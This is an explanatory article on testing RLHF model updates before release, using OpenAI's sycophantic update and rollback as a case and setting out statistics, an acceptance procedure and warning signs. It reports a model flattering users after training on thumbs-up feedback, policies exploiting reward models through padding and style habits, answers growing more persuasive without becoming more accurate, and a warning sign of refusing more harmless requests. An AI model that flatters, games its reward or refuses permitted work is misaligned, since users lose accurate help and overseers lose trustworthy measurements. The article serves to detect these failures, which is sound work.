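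Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

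OpenAI's accounts are definite about what the update contained and what the tests missed, but much less so about why the model became sycophantic. The second account presents its explanation as an early assessment:

| Reported as fact | Suspected |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal based on users' ratings | The combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check |
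| User feedback can favour agreeable answers | This feedback probably amplified the shift |
| Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases | Each of the changes may have contributed; OpenAI had no evidence that memory had a broad effect |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | – |

The first account says more bluntly that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without one of the changes, the obvious way to isolate a cause. Lambert writes that the feedback signal overpowered the main rewards, which is more definite than OpenAI's wording. Meta's experience makes the explanation more plausible, though. Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to favour thanks and flattery. Meta decided against using such predictions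 directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first account, it promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training.

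### What a test result can establish

Suppose people prefer the new policy's answer on 270 of 500 prompts, a win rate of 54%. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which here runs from 49.6% to 58.4%. This includes 50%, so the test does not establish a gain. Even if the true win rate is exactly 54%, a test on 500 prompts will establish a gain only about 43% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,200 prompts.

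Careless labelling shrinks a measured win rate just as it shrinks measured accuracy. With 20% of the labels wrong, a true win rate of 57% looks like 54%. Nie and colleagues tested a reward model that scores each answer separately. On pairs labelled by a single annotator, training seemed to improve the model's accuracy by at most a little over one percentage point. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the improvement was about 4 points.

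The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, but five versions of one question are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. For tests that give each answer a score, Miller recommends comparing the two models question by question, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Under his example assumptions, detecting a 3-point gain 80% of the time takes about 1,000 questions. Sampling more answers to each question also helps. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5.

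Running the old policy twice and comparing the results is worthwhile. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two results from the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In Kaplan's tests of self-interested behaviour, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 points.

An overall win rate can also hide a loss on some kinds of prompts. The 54% might be an average of 57% on 400 everyday prompts and 42% on 100 medical ones. The interval for the medical prompts runs from 32% to 52%, so the test doesn't establish a loss there either, but a large loss is still possible. "No significant loss" is a poor standard because a policy will almost always meet it if the test is small enough. A better standard is to set the largest tolerable loss in advance and require the interval to exclude anything worse.

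Detecting rare harms takes much larger tests. If a policy fails on a share $q$ of prompts, it passes 50 in a row with probability $(1-q)^{50}$. That probability is 5% when $q = 5.8\%$, so 50 prompts without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 6% with 95% confidence. For a larger test of $n$ prompts, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. A policy whose failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 2% will pass all 50 prompts 36% of the time. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

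An AI judge can grade thousands of answers, but developers have to allow for its mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate these from a small set of answers that people have labelled. Let TPR be the share of bad answers the judge flags and FPR the share of good answers it flags by mistake. A tolerated failure rate of $\alpha$ then corresponds to a flagged share of

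$$\alpha' = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha$$

Their test lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty in both rates. If the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, it would flag 5% of answers from a perfectly safe policy and 5.85% from a policy with 1% bad answers. If 1% is the tolerance, this gap is so small that, with 1,000 good answers labelled by people, even a perfectly safe policy would fail the test about two times in three, no matter how many answers the judge grades. For rare harms, it is usually better to have people read everything the judge flags, plus a sample of what it doesn't. The labelled answers should come from the new policy, because it may have learned to write bad answers that the judge misses.

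### Small losses over several rounds

Suppose each new policy is slightly worse than the last and wins 48% of comparisons with it. A test on 500 prompts has only about a 14% chance of establishing that loss, so all five rounds will pass unnoticed 46% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the losses add up on the log-odds scale:

$$5 \times \ln\frac{0.48}{0.52} = -0.40, \qquad \sigma(-0.40) = 0.40$$

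The fifth policy therefore wins only 40% of comparisons with the original. Comparing the two directly on 500 prompts would almost certainly reveal the loss. A rare harm can grow in the same way. If its rate starts at 0.2% and rises by half each round, it reaches 1.5% after five rounds, and a 50-prompt test of the fifth policy would find no failures 47% of the time.

Medical researchers use the term "biocreep" for what can happen when a slightly worse treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, so that treatments get worse over time (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*). *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine trials, recommends basing the tolerated loss partly on the original treatment's results against a placebo. The equivalent in RLHF is to compare every new policy with the original policy as well as the previous one.

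*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that an AI judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. With such a judge, each new policy can beat its predecessor while the latest one still loses to the original. This is a reason to compare each new policy with the original as well as with its predecessor.

### An acceptance procedure

1. Before the round, write down the tests, the sample sizes and the largest tolerable loss in each domain. Set aside prompts that nobody will use for training or for choosing checkpoints.
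2. Use the reward model and a small test to choose one candidate checkpoint, then test it on the reserved prompts. If developers test ten checkpoints that are no better than the old policy, and the results are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a significant gain.
3. Compare the candidate with both the previous and the original policy. Use people, an outside judge and checkable tasks, with the sampling settings that users will get.
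4. Report each domain and each serious harm separately.
5. Read the answers that the reward model scores highest, and those whose scores rose most. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, these are the most likely places to find it. People with the relevant expertise should read them, without a tight time limit.
6. Release the candidate to a small group first if it meets every limit. Give expert testers the power to delay a wider release.
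7. Keep the previous policy, its system prompt and its reward model ready to restore. Wolf and colleagues' policies did not recover from overoptimisation when they continued training with a new reward model, so a later round may not repair the damage.

Here is how an imaginary round might turn out:

| Test | Limit set in advance | Result and 95% limits | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the previous policy, 1,200 prompts | Win rate above 50% | 55% (52.2–57.8%) | Yes |
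| Against the original policy, 600 prompts | Win rate above 50% | 61% (57.1–64.9%) | Yes |
| Medical prompts, against the previous policy, 400 prompts | Win rate above 45% | 47% (42.1–51.9%) | No |
| Coding test, 1,000 problems | Loss no greater than 3 points | −0.5 points (−2.3 to 1.3) | Yes |
| Dangerous advice on overdoses, 3,000 prompts | Rate no higher than 0.1% | No failures (at most 0.1%) | Yes |

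The developers should keep the old policy for now, because the test has not ruled out a serious loss on medical questions. They could run a larger medical test, but they should fix its size first, since adding prompts until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely. If the win rate stayed at 47%, they would need about 2,400 prompts to rule out a true rate below 45%.

Meeting every limit would not prove a round safe. The definition of safe improvement allows no increase in any serious harm, and 3,000 prompts without a failure cannot exclude a rise in the failure rate from 0.01% to 0.05%. The limits at least record how much risk the developers accepted.

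### Warning signs

Some patterns are reasons to stop and investigate before the full set of tests is finished:

- The score and the length of answers rise together. The policy may be padding, so compare old and new answers of similar length. Lambert gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model that appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval in 2024 but did not hold up in real use. Gaming by length became so common that AlpacaEval added a correction for it.
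- Outside judges disagree with the reward model, or its preference for the new policy varies sharply between sources of prompts, as it did for Meta's version 12.
- The reward model prefers the new policy unusually often. Meta now tries to keep this figure below 65%, and engagement improved again over the next three versions. One failure and three successes are thin evidence for an exact threshold, and other products would need their own.
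- A habit of style suddenly becomes more common. Emoji use jumped in Meta's versions 11 and 12. Version 11 was one of the most successful, so the jump alone did not prove that anything was wrong. The reward model is not always to blame either. In one experiment, Meta hid emojis from it, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the policy copied them from earlier turns in the conversation.
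- The policy refuses more harmless requests, or repeats the same phrases to different users.
- People approve of more answers, but accuracy on questions with an answer key stays flat. The policy may be getting more persuasive without being right more often.
- Experienced testers dislike the new policy but can't say why. Ask them to collect examples, and try to turn what they find into a test before releasing the policy.
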